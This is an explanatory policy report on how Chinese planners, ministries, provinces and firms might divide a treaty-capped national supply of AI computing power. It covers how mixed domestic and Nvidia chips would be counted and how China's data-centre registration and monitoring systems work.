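# How China Would Divide a Capped Supply of AI Computing Power

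## What a capped allowance is and who would divide it in China

Computing power, often shortened to compute, is the capacity of chips to do calculations. AI developers need it to train a model, which means adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model's outputs improve, and to run the model each time someone uses it. The chips are expensive and few factories can make them, so several groups have proposed an international agreement to restrain AI by limiting computing power.

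If a treaty gave China a fixed amount of computing power, existing Chinese institutions would have to divide it among provinces, state bodies and private companies. State planners already steer new data centres toward chosen regions, state telecom companies build and connect many of them, and city governments subsidise small firms that rent capacity. No such treaty exists, so any account of the division is an inference from how these institutions work now and how they divided energy, industrial capacity and carbon allowances in the past.

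### Measuring computing power

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as a multiplication. FLOPS, with a capital S, is the number of such operations a machine can do per second. The two differ as kilometres differ from kilometres per hour. Training runs are measured in FLOP, and chips and data centres in FLOPS. China's official figures are in EFLOPS. One EFLOPS is a billion billion (10^18) operations per second.

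Accelerators are chips built for AI calculations. The usual standard of comparison is the H100, made by the American company Nvidia, which does roughly 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in AI training. Huawei's Ascend series is the best-known Chinese counterpart. Analysts often measure a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents, or multiples of one H100. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000. At full speed, those sixteen chips would take about a week to complete a training run of 10^22 operations (FLOP) and about two years to complete one of 10^24. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

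An allowance is the amount of computing power that a country, a province or a firm may hold or use under a cap. Whether a treaty creates an allowance to divide depends on what the treaty caps.

### Capping runs, stocks or production

A cap on training runs limits the FLOP that anyone may use to train one model. Like a speed limit, it applies to each developer separately, so one developer's run takes nothing away from another's. The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* sets this kind of cap despite its name, since its main provision bans developing AI systems above a threshold.

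A cap of 10^24 FLOP per run rations very little at the national level. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) gives China's AI computing capacity at the end of June 2026 as 2,185 EFLOPS. If all that hardware could run as one machine, which it couldn't, it would perform 10^24 operations in under eight minutes. A government could therefore fully comply with the cap, keep adding chips for years, and never have to refuse one province computing power because another had used it.

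A stock cap limits how many chips a country may hold, and a production cap limits how many its factories may make in a year. If the country imports chips, a production cap would presumably have to count those too. Either cap sets a total for the whole country, which then has to be divided because a chip that goes to Alibaba is one that a state laboratory does not get.

The two would lead to quite different politics inside China. Under a fixed stock, a newcomer can get chips only when a present holder gives some up or retires old ones. Under a production cap the total keeps growing, so officials can leave existing holders alone and argue only about the new chips, which is usually easier to settle. But Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that hardware and unused software techniques pile up while such a deal lasts, so a breakdown would set off a faster and more dangerous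 race than if there had been no deal. Anyone who shares that worry has a reason to prefer a fixed stock.

Some chip agreements would restrict which states can buy chips without capping how many they can buy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), for example, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which states without certified AI regulation could not import advanced chips.

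### Two designs for an agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all cognitive tasks, to cause human extinction if developers build it with present methods. Their draft mainly regulates training runs by size. Signatories would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft's fifteen articles adds a limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, the further training a model gets after the main run.

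The design would check compliance through chips. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about what a well-funded university laboratory owns, would have to move into a monitored facility. An international technical body would monitor chip factories and approve sales and transfers of advanced chips. An Executive Council above it, at first made up of only the United States and China, would decide by unanimity. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve each monitored run on site.

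The summary lists no national quota of chips, but two provisions could still leave China with a limited supply to divide. The monitored facilities have to be few enough for inspectors to cover, so someone in Beijing would choose which cities keep large clusters and which lose them. A body that must approve every sale of advanced chips could also in effect cap production by approving fewer sales, without any amendment. Both are inferences from the articles, and MIRI describes neither as a purpose of the draft.

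The other design assigns each country a number directly. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario by forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI down so that superintelligence arrives in 2040. The forecasters recommend this course, which they call "Plan A", but do not predict it. Under the plan, as quoted by Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, countries would cap their total production of robots and computing power, and companies would need permits to build either. The state would have these permits "sold to the highest bidder", holders could trade them freely, and citizens would receive the revenue as a dividend. The three economists treat the scheme as equivalent to a tax on compute and robots that funds a basic income, but harder to evade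 because companies must pay before they build anything.

The cap is not very tight by today's standards. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely sympathetic review on the forum LessWrong, reports the limit as fourfold growth in production each year, with an American cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. The notes to 80,000 Hours' interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, describe the cap as limiting growth to one doubling a year. That description appears in a passage on economic output, so the two figures may well refer to different things.

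The reviewer on LessWrong thinks the split between the two countries would be the hardest part to negotiate and sees no obvious basis for it. A limit per head would cut into China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to freezing whatever each side had on the day of signing. With computing power, the two countries' interests are probably reversed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates, on deliberately generous assumptions, that Huawei would make two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, equal to only 4 percent and then 2 percent of the computing power that Nvidia sells. On those numbers, a split by present output would leave China with very little, so Chinese negotiators would have good reason to argue for a split by population.

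Neither design settles who would divide the allowance inside China. Plan A creates no global regulator, and 80,000 Hours reports that each country would regulate its own companies while the others verify the result. The permit auction is part of the plan's account of the United States, and nothing would oblige Beijing to sell allowances rather than assign them. MIRI's draft would require each signatory to create or empower a domestic agency to enforce the draft's limits on research, but each government would choose the agency.

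### Where the talks stand

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but nothing they have announced limits computing power. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington for three days in late September 2026. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), both sides then said they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, and they scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). They expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariffs still unresolved.

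The only limits on China's computing power today come from Washington, and China has not agreed to them. Bessent said Nvidia's second-tier chip, the H200, was still the best chip China could buy under licence. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent advanced chips.

The talks are near the start of the path that MIRI sketches. The early stages are secure channels between senior officials, domestic tracking of chips, and a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure. The incident channel fits these early stages. Verifiable limits on training come later. Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20 percent.

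### The case against counting and capping

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that the "count-and-cap" logic of arms control suits missiles but not AI. A missile is only a weapon, whereas the same AI model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign "with no inspectable change in inventory". In the paper's view, countries compete over chip-hours, trained models, engineers and electricity, none of which is easy to inspect or cap. (According to a note in the paper, Claude 4.7 largely wrote the section that makes most of this case.) The paper also claims that Beijing favours AI arms control because American companies would obey the rules and the Communist Party would make sure Chinese ones did not.

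Proponents answer that they want to count chips, which are easier to count than most things governments regulate. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post whose author wrote a little of the plan's text, outlines the argument. Only a few companies design AI chips, and only a few factories make them. Most existing chips are in data centres that are too large and use too much power to hide, and sales records can be used to trace most of the rest. The planners estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a project hidden in the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to become dangerous. A second Astral Codex Ten post, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, compares the rules to those for addictive medicines in the United States, where factories and pharmacies must register and allow inspections.

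The proponents have the stronger case on whether chips can be counted. Dodge and Hochberg themselves want Washington to deny China chips and the tools for making them, which works only if somebody can track where chips go. They do point out that officials currently do this badly, citing a smuggling case in Singapore and at least eleven Chinese entities that sought restricted chips through cloud services. Their point about use is harder to answer, because counting chips does not show whether a data centre is training a new model or serving customers with an old one. Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors to have continuing physical access until tamper-resistant controls on the chips can do the job. Inspectors would need to know how chips are used to enforce a cap on training runs, but not a cap on stock or production.

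To accuse China of bad faith is to assume that its leadership would want provinces and companies to exceed their shares, or at least would not stop them. The designers would address this by having each side audit the other's sites, so that the deal does not depend on trust.

Another critic, the policy writer Séb Krier, objects that a ceiling on global compute creates "state-administered scarcity rents", the extra income that permit holders get when there are too few permits. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that the deal sets up no central planner and leaves more companies and countries at the frontier than there would be without it. This answers the complaint about planning but not the one about rents. In the scenario, a permit for a single robot costs on the order of $200,000 in 2032. If permits to build data centres became scarce in the same way, they would be worth a lot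 of money, and every province and company in China would lobby whoever handed them out.

### How much there is to divide

China had 2,185 EFLOPS of what its statistics call intelligent computing, the category suited to AI, in June 2026, the latest month with a national figure. That was 177 percent more than a year earlier, which implies roughly 790 EFLOPS in mid-2025. In September the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a plan for the communications sector that sets a target of 9,800 EFLOPS by the end of 2030, as part of 3.8 trillion yuan ($566 billion) of spending on information infrastructure.

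The target is modest next to recent growth. Going from 2,185 to 9,800 EFLOPS in four and a half years takes growth of about 40 percent a year, so the ministry may have picked a number it expects to beat. The target is also modest next to Plan A. Capacity that grew fourfold each year would pass 9,800 EFLOPS in about thirteen months, and Plan A's American cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents is about five hundred times the Chinese target, going by nominal chip speeds. Much of that gap arises because Plan A assumes an economy that AI has already transformed. Still, a cap that allowed fourfold growth a year would not constrain China's published plans, so officials would have no shortage to divide. Dividing the supply would become contentious only under a much lower cap, such as one near the present stock or one well below China's own 2030 target.

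### The Chinese bodies involved

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planner, drafts the five-year plans, approves large investment projects and sets targets for the provinces, including for energy use. It is the body most likely to divide a capped supply of computing power because it has the most practice in turning one national number into thirty-one provincial ones. It would also build on existing controls. Rosa & Roubini (2026), a consultancy, reports that Beijing has responded to a wave of overbuilding by tightening approvals and requiring minimum rates of use, and that it is exploring a state-run national cloud to pool and allocate capacity. The consultancy does not say which agency is responsible for these steps, but the NDRC routinely approves projects.

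The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees telecoms and data centres, and it holds the data on the country's computing power. At a conference in September 2026 it announced that it had achieved coordinated nationwide monitoring of computing power. China Daily also reports more than 70 transmission channels between computing hubs and key regions, and 17 approved regional nodes through which data centres are to work together. The ministry's chief engineer, Zhong Zhihong, named better use of existing capacity as one of the next tasks. If the NDRC wrote the quotas, it would probably have to rely on MIIT's data, which would give the ministry a say in what gets counted.

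The government set up the National Data Administration, the newest of the central bodies, in 2023 to coordinate data resources and the infrastructure that carries them. Its work on a national computing network overlaps with MIIT's work on connecting data centres, and a cap would force the leadership to decide which of the two runs the scheduling. Because the NDRC manages the administration, a planner who wanted day-to-day control of allowances without relying on MIIT could place that control there.

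Provincial governments would receive allowances and divide them further. They find land and electricity for data centres, approve many of the smaller projects, and compete with one another for investment. That competition helped cause the overbuilding, low use and cancelled projects that Rosa & Roubini describe. A half-empty data centre would use up part of the national cap while producing little. But if officials gave out allowances in proportion to installed capacity, the provinces that had overbuilt would benefit most.

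The three state telecom operators, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, own a growing share of the data centres and the networks that connect them. China Mobile says it has contracted for more than 7 gigawatts of AI data centres. Its general manager, Chen Yangfan, lists scheduling across regions and investment in chip companies among the company's priorities. The operators could therefore run shared capacity for the state, but they would also be asking for their own allowances, and it is not obvious that the same company should do both.

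Private platforms have the most to lose. BISI's *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China* names Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance as the "Big Three" of Chinese cloud computing and says Chinese companies, led by ByteDance, were preparing to order up to $14 billion of Nvidia chips for 2026. The three also train their own models, as do smaller developers such as DeepSeek. The state's priorities may not match theirs. Kyle Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that Chinese policymakers do not aim at artificial general intelligence and want AI that speeds up a wide range of industries and services. Officials with that goal would rather spread a scarce allowance over many users than let one company put most of its share into a single frontier model. Beijing has already interfered with what the platforms buy. According to BISI, it told customs to block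 imports of the H200 and warned technology companies against purchasing it. In November Bessent said there was a "paucity of orders" for the chip from China and attributed it to the country's effort to build its own.

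## Counting different chips in one unit

Before officials can divide the national supply of computing power, they have to decide what counts as one unit. American export rules and Chinese industrial policy have left China with more than a dozen kinds of AI chip, which differ in speed, memory and the software they run.

### What is in the stock

The most detailed public inventory is Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Zakaria tried to count every chip that Chinese companies had obtained by any route. The Nvidia chips they could buy changed with American export rules. Until October 2022 they could buy the A100, then one of Nvidia's best chips. For the next year Nvidia sold them the A800 and H800, which calculate about as fast as the A100 and H100 respectively but exchange data with other chips more slowly, because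 the rules restricted that speed. After the United States tightened the limits on calculating speed in October 2023, Nvidia designed the H20, which calculates slowly but has fast memory. Chinese buyers took about 1.5 million H20s before the United States stopped the sales in April 2025. Smugglers have also brought in H100s, H200s and the newer B200, which does about 2.5 times as many operations per second as an H100.

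Huawei makes most of the domestic chips. Zakaria counts about 600,000 of its Ascend 910B and 650,000 of the stronger 910C. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, has sold about 470,000 chips, Baidu's unit Kunlunxin 200,000, and the Beijing company Cambricon 170,000. At least eight smaller designers make the rest.

A plain count of chips would be a poor basis for a cap, since one B200 does nearly twenty times as many operations per second as the average Kunlunxin chip. Analysts usually convert chips to H100-equivalents instead. In its public database *AI Chip Sales*, the research group Epoch AI does this by dividing a chip's 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of those chips. Epoch AI puts Huawei's output at 180,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 530,000 in 2025. Cambricon sold about 110,000 of its main chip, the Siyuan 590, in 2025, which is less than 30,000 H100-equivalents,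 but it aims to make 500,000 chips in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least by the speeds the makers advertise.

### Precision

The formats FP16, FP8 and FP4 store each number in 16, 8 and 4 bits (binary digits), respectively. Using fewer bits means coarser rounding, but the numbers take up less memory and the chip can process more of them per second, so halving the bits usually doubles the speed. An H100 does 0.99 PFLOPS at FP16 (one PFLOPS is 10^15 operations per second) and 1.98 PFLOPS at FP8. Readers can therefore misjudge a chip's speed by a factor of two or four if the format isn't given.

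One solution is to multiply a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it processes. American export officials call the result total processing performance. An H100 scores about 15,800 at either precision. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) describes a rule from the end of the Biden administration that set national caps in this unit. Countries such as Switzerland and Saudi Arabia could each have imported chips with a combined score of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025.

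Multiplying by bits doesn't help when a chip lacks a format. The Ascend 910C has no FP8, so DeepSeek has converted its models to INT8, a format of 8-bit whole numbers, to run them on it, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. Huawei's newer Ascend 950PR supports FP8 and FP4. Huawei's roadmap lists it at 2 PFLOPS at FP4, more than the 910C reaches in any format, but at FP16 it should reach only about 0.5 PFLOPS, compared with the 910C's 0.8. The 950PR would therefore rank below the 910C in a count at FP16 but above it in a count at each chip's lowest precision.

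Sellers advertise the speed that makes their chips look best. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* reports that Huawei markets the first card built on the 950PR at 1.56 PFLOPS of FP4, and as 2.87 times faster than the H20, which cannot natively run FP4. Dividing that FP4 speed by the H100's FP16 speed would rate the card at 1.6 H100s, but comparing both at eight bits gives about 0.4.

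Even a chip's basic specifications can be uncertain. For the Siyuan 590, Epoch AI uses an INT8 speed that makes it 0.26 of an H100, but a slide reportedly from a talk by Cambricon's co-founder gives an FP16 speed that would make it 0.35.

### Memory, links and software

Operations per second matter most when a chip spends its time calculating, but chips often spend their time waiting for data. A language model writes its answer one word fragment at a time, and the chip has to read the model from memory again for each fragment. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chip can read per second, therefore often limits its speed, while memory size determines how much of a model fits on one chip. In training, developers spread a large model over thousands of chips that constantly exchange partial results, so slow links between chips leave all of them idle for part of the time.

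The table compares four chips, with each figure also given in brackets as a multiple of the H100's. The Ascend specifications are Huawei's figures, as listed in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*, except for the 910C's 8-bit speed. Huawei has not published that figure, so the table uses Epoch AI's estimate.

| Chip | 8-bit speed, PFLOPS | Memory, GB | Memory bandwidth, TB/s | Links to other chips, TB/s |
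|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.98 (1.00) | 80 | 3.35 (1.00) | 0.9 (1.0) |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.30 (0.15) | 96 | 4.0 (1.19) | 0.9 (1.0) |
| Ascend 910C | about 1.5 (0.77) | 128 | 3.2 (0.96) | 0.78 (0.9) |
| Ascend 950PR (roadmap) | 1.0 (0.51) | 128 | 1.6 (0.48) | 2.0 (2.2) |

The H20 ranks last by speed but first by memory bandwidth. China's 1.5 million H20s equal about 224,000 H100s by speed, but 1.8 million by memory bandwidth. Zakaria uses the speed-based figure but concedes that the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at running a finished model for users.

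The 950PR has the fastest links and the slowest memory, and the version on sale, the Atlas 350 card, falls short of the roadmap. TrendForce lists it with 112 GB of memory and 1.4 TB/s of memory bandwidth. Epoch AI reports that the 950DT, planned for the last quarter of 2026, has the same computing core but more memory, with 4 TB/s of bandwidth. Counting chips by computing speed alone would treat the 950PR and the 950DT as identical.

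The speed of the links between chips barely affects the count in the usual unit. An H800 counts as one H100, although Nvidia deliberately slowed its links. Chinese makers have been working hard on links, since fast ones let them make up for weak chips by using more of them. Huawei says the links on its 950 chips are 2.5 times as fast as the 910C's. According to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026), almost every big vendor at Shanghai's AI conference in July showed a "supernode", a group of chips wired closely enough to work as one machine. Sugon, a Chinese server maker, showed a cluster of 100,000 domestically made chips.

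Software lowers the value of the domestic chips further. Most AI code is written for Nvidia hardware, so Ascend users have to adapt it. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference* gives a rough measure of the loss. The 910C has 77 percent of the H100's rated speed but did only about 60 percent of its work in serving models. The loss is probably larger in training. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* analysed the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's platform in May 2026 and found only one notable developer, Zhipu, whose own documents disclosed training on Ascend chips. This is weak evidence, because other developers, including DeepSeek, reportedly train on Ascend without disclosing it.

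It also means that a national total cannot work as a single pool. Two data centres with a thousand H100-equivalents each, one with Nvidia chips and one with Ascends, don't add up to a training cluster of two thousand H100-equivalents. *智能算力服务研究报告（2026年）* (2026), a report on AI computing services by CAICT, the ministry's research academy, lists the scattering of different kinds of chips across regions among the things holding the industry back.

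### Converting the official figure

China's official total can at least go into H100-equivalents, because the precision is known. Xinhua, the state news agency, labelled the June 2026 figure of 2,185 EFLOPS as FP16 in its account of a government press conference. One EFLOPS is 1,000 PFLOPS, so the sum is:

2,185,000 PFLOPS ÷ 0.99 PFLOPS per H100 ≈ 2.2 million H100-equivalents

This assumes that the ministry added up the makers' rated speeds, which is likely, since testing every machine would be a huge job. The total had reached 2,592 EFLOPS, or about 2.6 million, by the end of September, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026).

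Such comparisons make no sense unless they state the precision. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compares the ministry's figure with the Top500 list of supercomputers, though it notes that the two are not directly comparable. The Top500 test uses 64-bit numbers, and the list covers only machines whose owners submit results.

Zakaria's independent estimate is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Nearly all of the gap between this estimate and the lower official June figure comes from about a million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, which Zakaria includes. Without those, Zakaria's total is 1.8 million. The estimate mostly describes the stock at the end of 2025, when the official figure was 1,590 EFLOPS, or 1.6 million H100-equivalents, according to Xinhua's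 *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026). The two figures are close, given how uncertain they are.

The agreement depends on counting smuggled chips. Zakaria's 1.8 million H100-equivalents consist of 904,000 from domestic chips, 460,000 from legal imports and 452,000 from smuggled chips. Juniewicz (2026), in *Diversion and resale*, a study for Epoch AI, gives a higher estimate of 660,000 for smuggled chips, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Legal imports and domestic chips together come to 1.2 to 1.4 million on these estimates, less than the ministry reported. So the ministry's total may well include many smuggled chips, which is plausible because selling them is not illegal inside China. It may also include old or weak chips that outside researchers ignore, or local operators may have overreported.

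ChinaTalk also published Corvino's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which starts from how much computing China's AI services and training runs need and also arrives at 2.8 million. The match is less impressive than it looks because the total depends on an assumption about how many chips are in use. Corvino calculated that the known work needs at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumed that 20 percent of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment. At 10 percent the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30 percent 1.9 million.

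The official figure also rose by about a million H100-equivalents in the first nine months of 2026, nearly twice Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output in 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations' deliberately generous forecast of two million Huawei chips in 2026 would roughly cover the increase. If Huawei made many fewer, some of the growth must have come from imports, smaller Chinese makers, or existing chips that the ministry had not counted before.

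### The rules that favour domestic chips

Chinese organisations cannot choose freely among these chips. After Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Beijing restricted imports of the chip. The Financial Times reported that in September China's internet regulator told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. In October it reported that customs officers were checking for Nvidia chips at major ports. Customs blocked the H200 in early 2026, and private firms have since needed state approval to buy it.

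Under the strictest rule, which Reuters reported in November 2025, new data centres with any state funding could use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. A draft national plan for data centres would set a domestic share of 80 percent. Outsiders know most of these rules only through press reports of unpublished instructions, so the exceptions are unclear.

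The state is pushing its own data centres, and those of any company that takes state money, toward Ascend chips. Many of the private platforms' chips are Nvidia models bought before the rules tightened. Any choice of unit therefore favours one group over the other.

### Who gains from each unit

Suppose each holder gets an allowance of 10,000 H100-equivalents, counted by rated speed. A company with H100s can run 10,000 of them. A state-funded data centre with Ascend 910Cs can run 13,000, but if each does 60 percent of an H100's work, together they do the work of only 7,800 H100s. The data centre loses more than a fifth of its allowance because it follows the state's purchasing rules. A platform with H20s does best, at least for serving models, because it can run about 67,000 of them, which have the combined memory bandwidth of 80,000 H100s.

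Counting by memory bandwidth would take that advantage away from the platforms. It would also favour the 950PR, which would count as less than half a unit, so Huawei's customers would probably support this method. But it would understate what chips can do in training, the use that worries most supporters of a cap.

Officials could run standard tests on each type of chip and count its measured performance against holders' allowances. This sounds like the fairest method, but the results would soon go out of date because Huawei's software is improving. Each time officials updated them, they would in effect shrink the allowances of everyone who used Huawei's chips. Chipmakers would also have a reason to do badly on the tests.

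Beijing might instead keep the simple count and apply a discount to domestic chips as an industrial policy, but a treaty partner would probably not recognise the discount. Suppose Beijing counted a domestic chip with 77 percent of an H100's rated speed as 60 percent of an H100, and discounted other domestic chips in proportion. Zakaria's 904,000 H100-equivalents of domestic chips would then use only about 700,000 of the allowances inside China but still 904,000 under the treaty. Other users, most obviously the private companies with Nvidia chips, would have to give up the difference of about 200,000, which is nearly as much as all the H20s in the country.

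The American rule that Rhodium describes did not count weaker chips such as the H20. If a treaty did the same, with a threshold just above the H20's speed, it would leave out the H20s and the average chips from T-Head and Kunlunxin. Those chips number more than two million and together do as many operations per second as 320,000 H100s.

### Cheating the count

Nvidia has already redesigned its chips to stay within US export rules while preserving much of their usefulness. When the rules limited arithmetic speed and the links between chips together, it slowed the links. When they limited arithmetic speed more strictly, it reduced that speed and kept the memory fast. Under a cap on rated speed, Huawei would have good reason to favor fast memory over arithmetic speed too, and the 950DT is already a step in that direction.

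The weakness affects thresholds too. Scher and colleagues would leave 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. Counted by 8-bit speed, that could be 106 H20s in one room, which together could read from memory as fast as 126 H100s. They would be slow at training, but they could serve a powerful existing model to many people.

Holders could also cheat by making false declarations. Huawei sells several versions of a chip under nearly the same name. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found five models of the first-generation Ascend 910, and published speeds for the later 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second at FP16. A data centre that registered its fastest 910Bs as the slowest version would hide 30 percent of their capacity, and an inspector who only counted chips would not notice. Holders could also report working chips as broken. Neither ChinaTalk nor Epoch AI subtracts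 worn-out chips from its totals, so outsiders have no good estimate of how many failures to expect.

The definition also leaves out some chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that an agreement has to name the chip types it covers. The study excludes consumer graphics cards and leaves open whether enough of them could break an agreement. Capacity rented abroad is a much larger gap. If a treaty counted chips toward the country where they are located, Chinese companies could keep using a million H100-equivalents in Malaysia and elsewhere without drawing on China's allowance. If it counted them toward the user's country, Beijing would need records from foreign cloud companies and would have to cut domestic users' share by the amount used abroad.

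Whether holders overstated or understated their stock would depend on how Beijing divided the total. So far, the ministry has collected its figures when a high number presumably reflected well on a province. If officials gave out allowances in proportion to existing stock, every holder would want to declare as much as possible before the baseline date, including chips that were old, idle or still in their boxes. After that date, they would want to declare as little as possible.

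## Registering who holds the computing power

Officials can enforce shares of a national allowance only if they know who holds the chips. China has surveyed its data centres since at least 2023, but mainly to plan new ones and find customers for half-empty ones, and this purpose affects what the records cover. The yearly surveys collect a little information from many operators, while a newer automatic reporting system collects much more, probably from fewer operators.

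### The 2025 plan and its codes

In May 2025 MIIT issued the *算力互联互通行动计划*, an action plan for connecting the country's computing power. Regions had mostly built their own facilities to their own standards. *织就算力一张网* (2026), a Chinese newspaper feature, calls the results "computing islands". The ministry wanted customers to be able to find and rent idle chips anywhere in the country, whoever owned them, so sellers had to describe their chips in a common form. The plan gives each pool of computing power a code that records its owner, industry, location, type and specification. The ministry aimed to finish the standards and codes by 2026 and to connect almost all "public" computing power by 2028.

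Under the ministry's design for the regional nodes, the *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, a supplier registers with its regional node, which verifies the supplier and issues it a code. Once the national node has the code on file, the supplier can sell through the network. Gateway software then collects data on the supplier's operations, and the regional node passes the data to the national node. Companies run the trading side of a regional node, but the ministry's local branches manage the codes and the monitoring.

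The NDRC could attach any allowances to these codes, since each already identifies an owner and a place. But each code covers a whole pool of chips, so if an owner quietly moved some out, officials would learn of it only from the owner's data.

### What operators report

The Shanghai commission that oversees industry and information technology ran the city's part of the 2023 survey. Companies returned their forms both by e-mail and on stamped paper (上海市经济和信息化委员会, 2024). A year later, they entered their data online through the registration system of the ministry's China Computing Power Platform, according to that round's notice (上海市经济和信息化委员会, *上海市经济信息化委关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知*, 2025).

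In spring 2025 the NDRC, MIIT and the National Data Administration ordered a more thorough national census. Shanghai's notice of the census, from 上海市经济和信息化委员会 (2025), went to telecom operators, data-centre companies and cloud companies. They had to report each facility's chips, the domestic share of those chips, its investment and how full its racks were, as of midnight on 31 March 2025. The census also covered planned sites and those under construction. The three agencies should therefore have something close to a list of large holders for that date.

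In January 2026 MIIT ordered that automated monitoring cover all 31 provinces and "key" computing companies by the end of the year, using the same platform and with checks on data quality, according to the state television reporters 王 and 孙 (2026) in *工业和信息化部:全面开展算力态势感知自动化监测工作*.

The most detailed public example is from Xiamen, a city in Fujian province. The technical specification of the city's scheduling platform, 厦门市算力调度服务平台 (2025), lists what data centres must report every day. They report each chip's ID, brand, model and rated speed, giving the maximum if the speed is a range. They also report each customer's name, company registration number and the amount of computing power it rented, split into domestic and Nvidia chips, along with 24 hourly readings of processor and memory use. An official could use this data to tell which customers were using their chips and which were leaving them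 idle. Other cities may require much less.

### Whether owners must report

The surveys are worded as orders. Shanghai's notice for the 2025 census makes each company responsible for its own figures and threatens to hold companies to account for bad data, but it names no fine. 国家统计局's *数字经济统计监测制度* (2026), the statistics bureau's rules for surveys of the digital economy, reprints the fines in China's Statistics Law, which go up to 500,000 yuan for refusing to report or reporting falsely. It is unclear whether the law covers other ministries' computing surveys. Even if it does, the maximum fine is about $75,000, a little more than the price of two H100s.

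Automatic reporting looks partly voluntary. The 2025 plan does not explicitly require private owners to report, and it has no penalties. The ministry's cover notice, 工业和信息化部 (2025), is addressed to provincial authorities, five state-owned network companies and "relevant units". In June 2026 Shanghai was still inviting suppliers to join its monitoring platform. The city's data bureau and communications regulator, 上海市数据局、上海市通信管理局 (2026), asked applicants to promise to report their capacity, and offered introductions to customers and possible subsidies in return. Officials would have little need to offer these incentives if every owner already had to report.

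Beijing could change this quickly under a cap. It could refuse an allowance to any owner without a code, and tell provinces to withhold electricity from data centres that had no allowance. Large owners would then have to register to operate.

### Seventy percent or nationwide

In July 2026 Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state research institute in Shenzhen, described a three-stage roadmap for the national network. The first stage is to pool the country's computing resources, and about 70 percent of them were already in one database, updated in real time, according to China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026). In the second stage, over the next five years, the network would start to coordinate computing tasks among selected participants, at first inside companies or between firms that already cooperate. In the third, which Gao thought could take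 one or two decades, tasks would move between providers without users knowing where the work was done.

Eight weeks later MIIT announced that it had achieved coordinated monitoring nationwide. It is much more likely that the two statements refer to different things than that the missing 30 percent joined in those eight weeks. The ministry's January target was about provinces and key companies, so the ministry could meet it once every province was sending data, even if many owners in each province sent none. Gao was referring to the share of resources. He and the ministry may also have meant different databases. CAICT's *算力互联网体系架构研究报告* (2026) lists several networks growing side by side, including those of the telecom operators and the cities.

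The speed of the ministry's success also suggests that it defines monitoring loosely. *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform* (Zhu, 2025) reports that only ten provinces had connected their platforms to the national one in August 2025, and that officials expected to fully integrate all 31 by 2028. Collecting data from a province is presumably much easier than integrating its platform.

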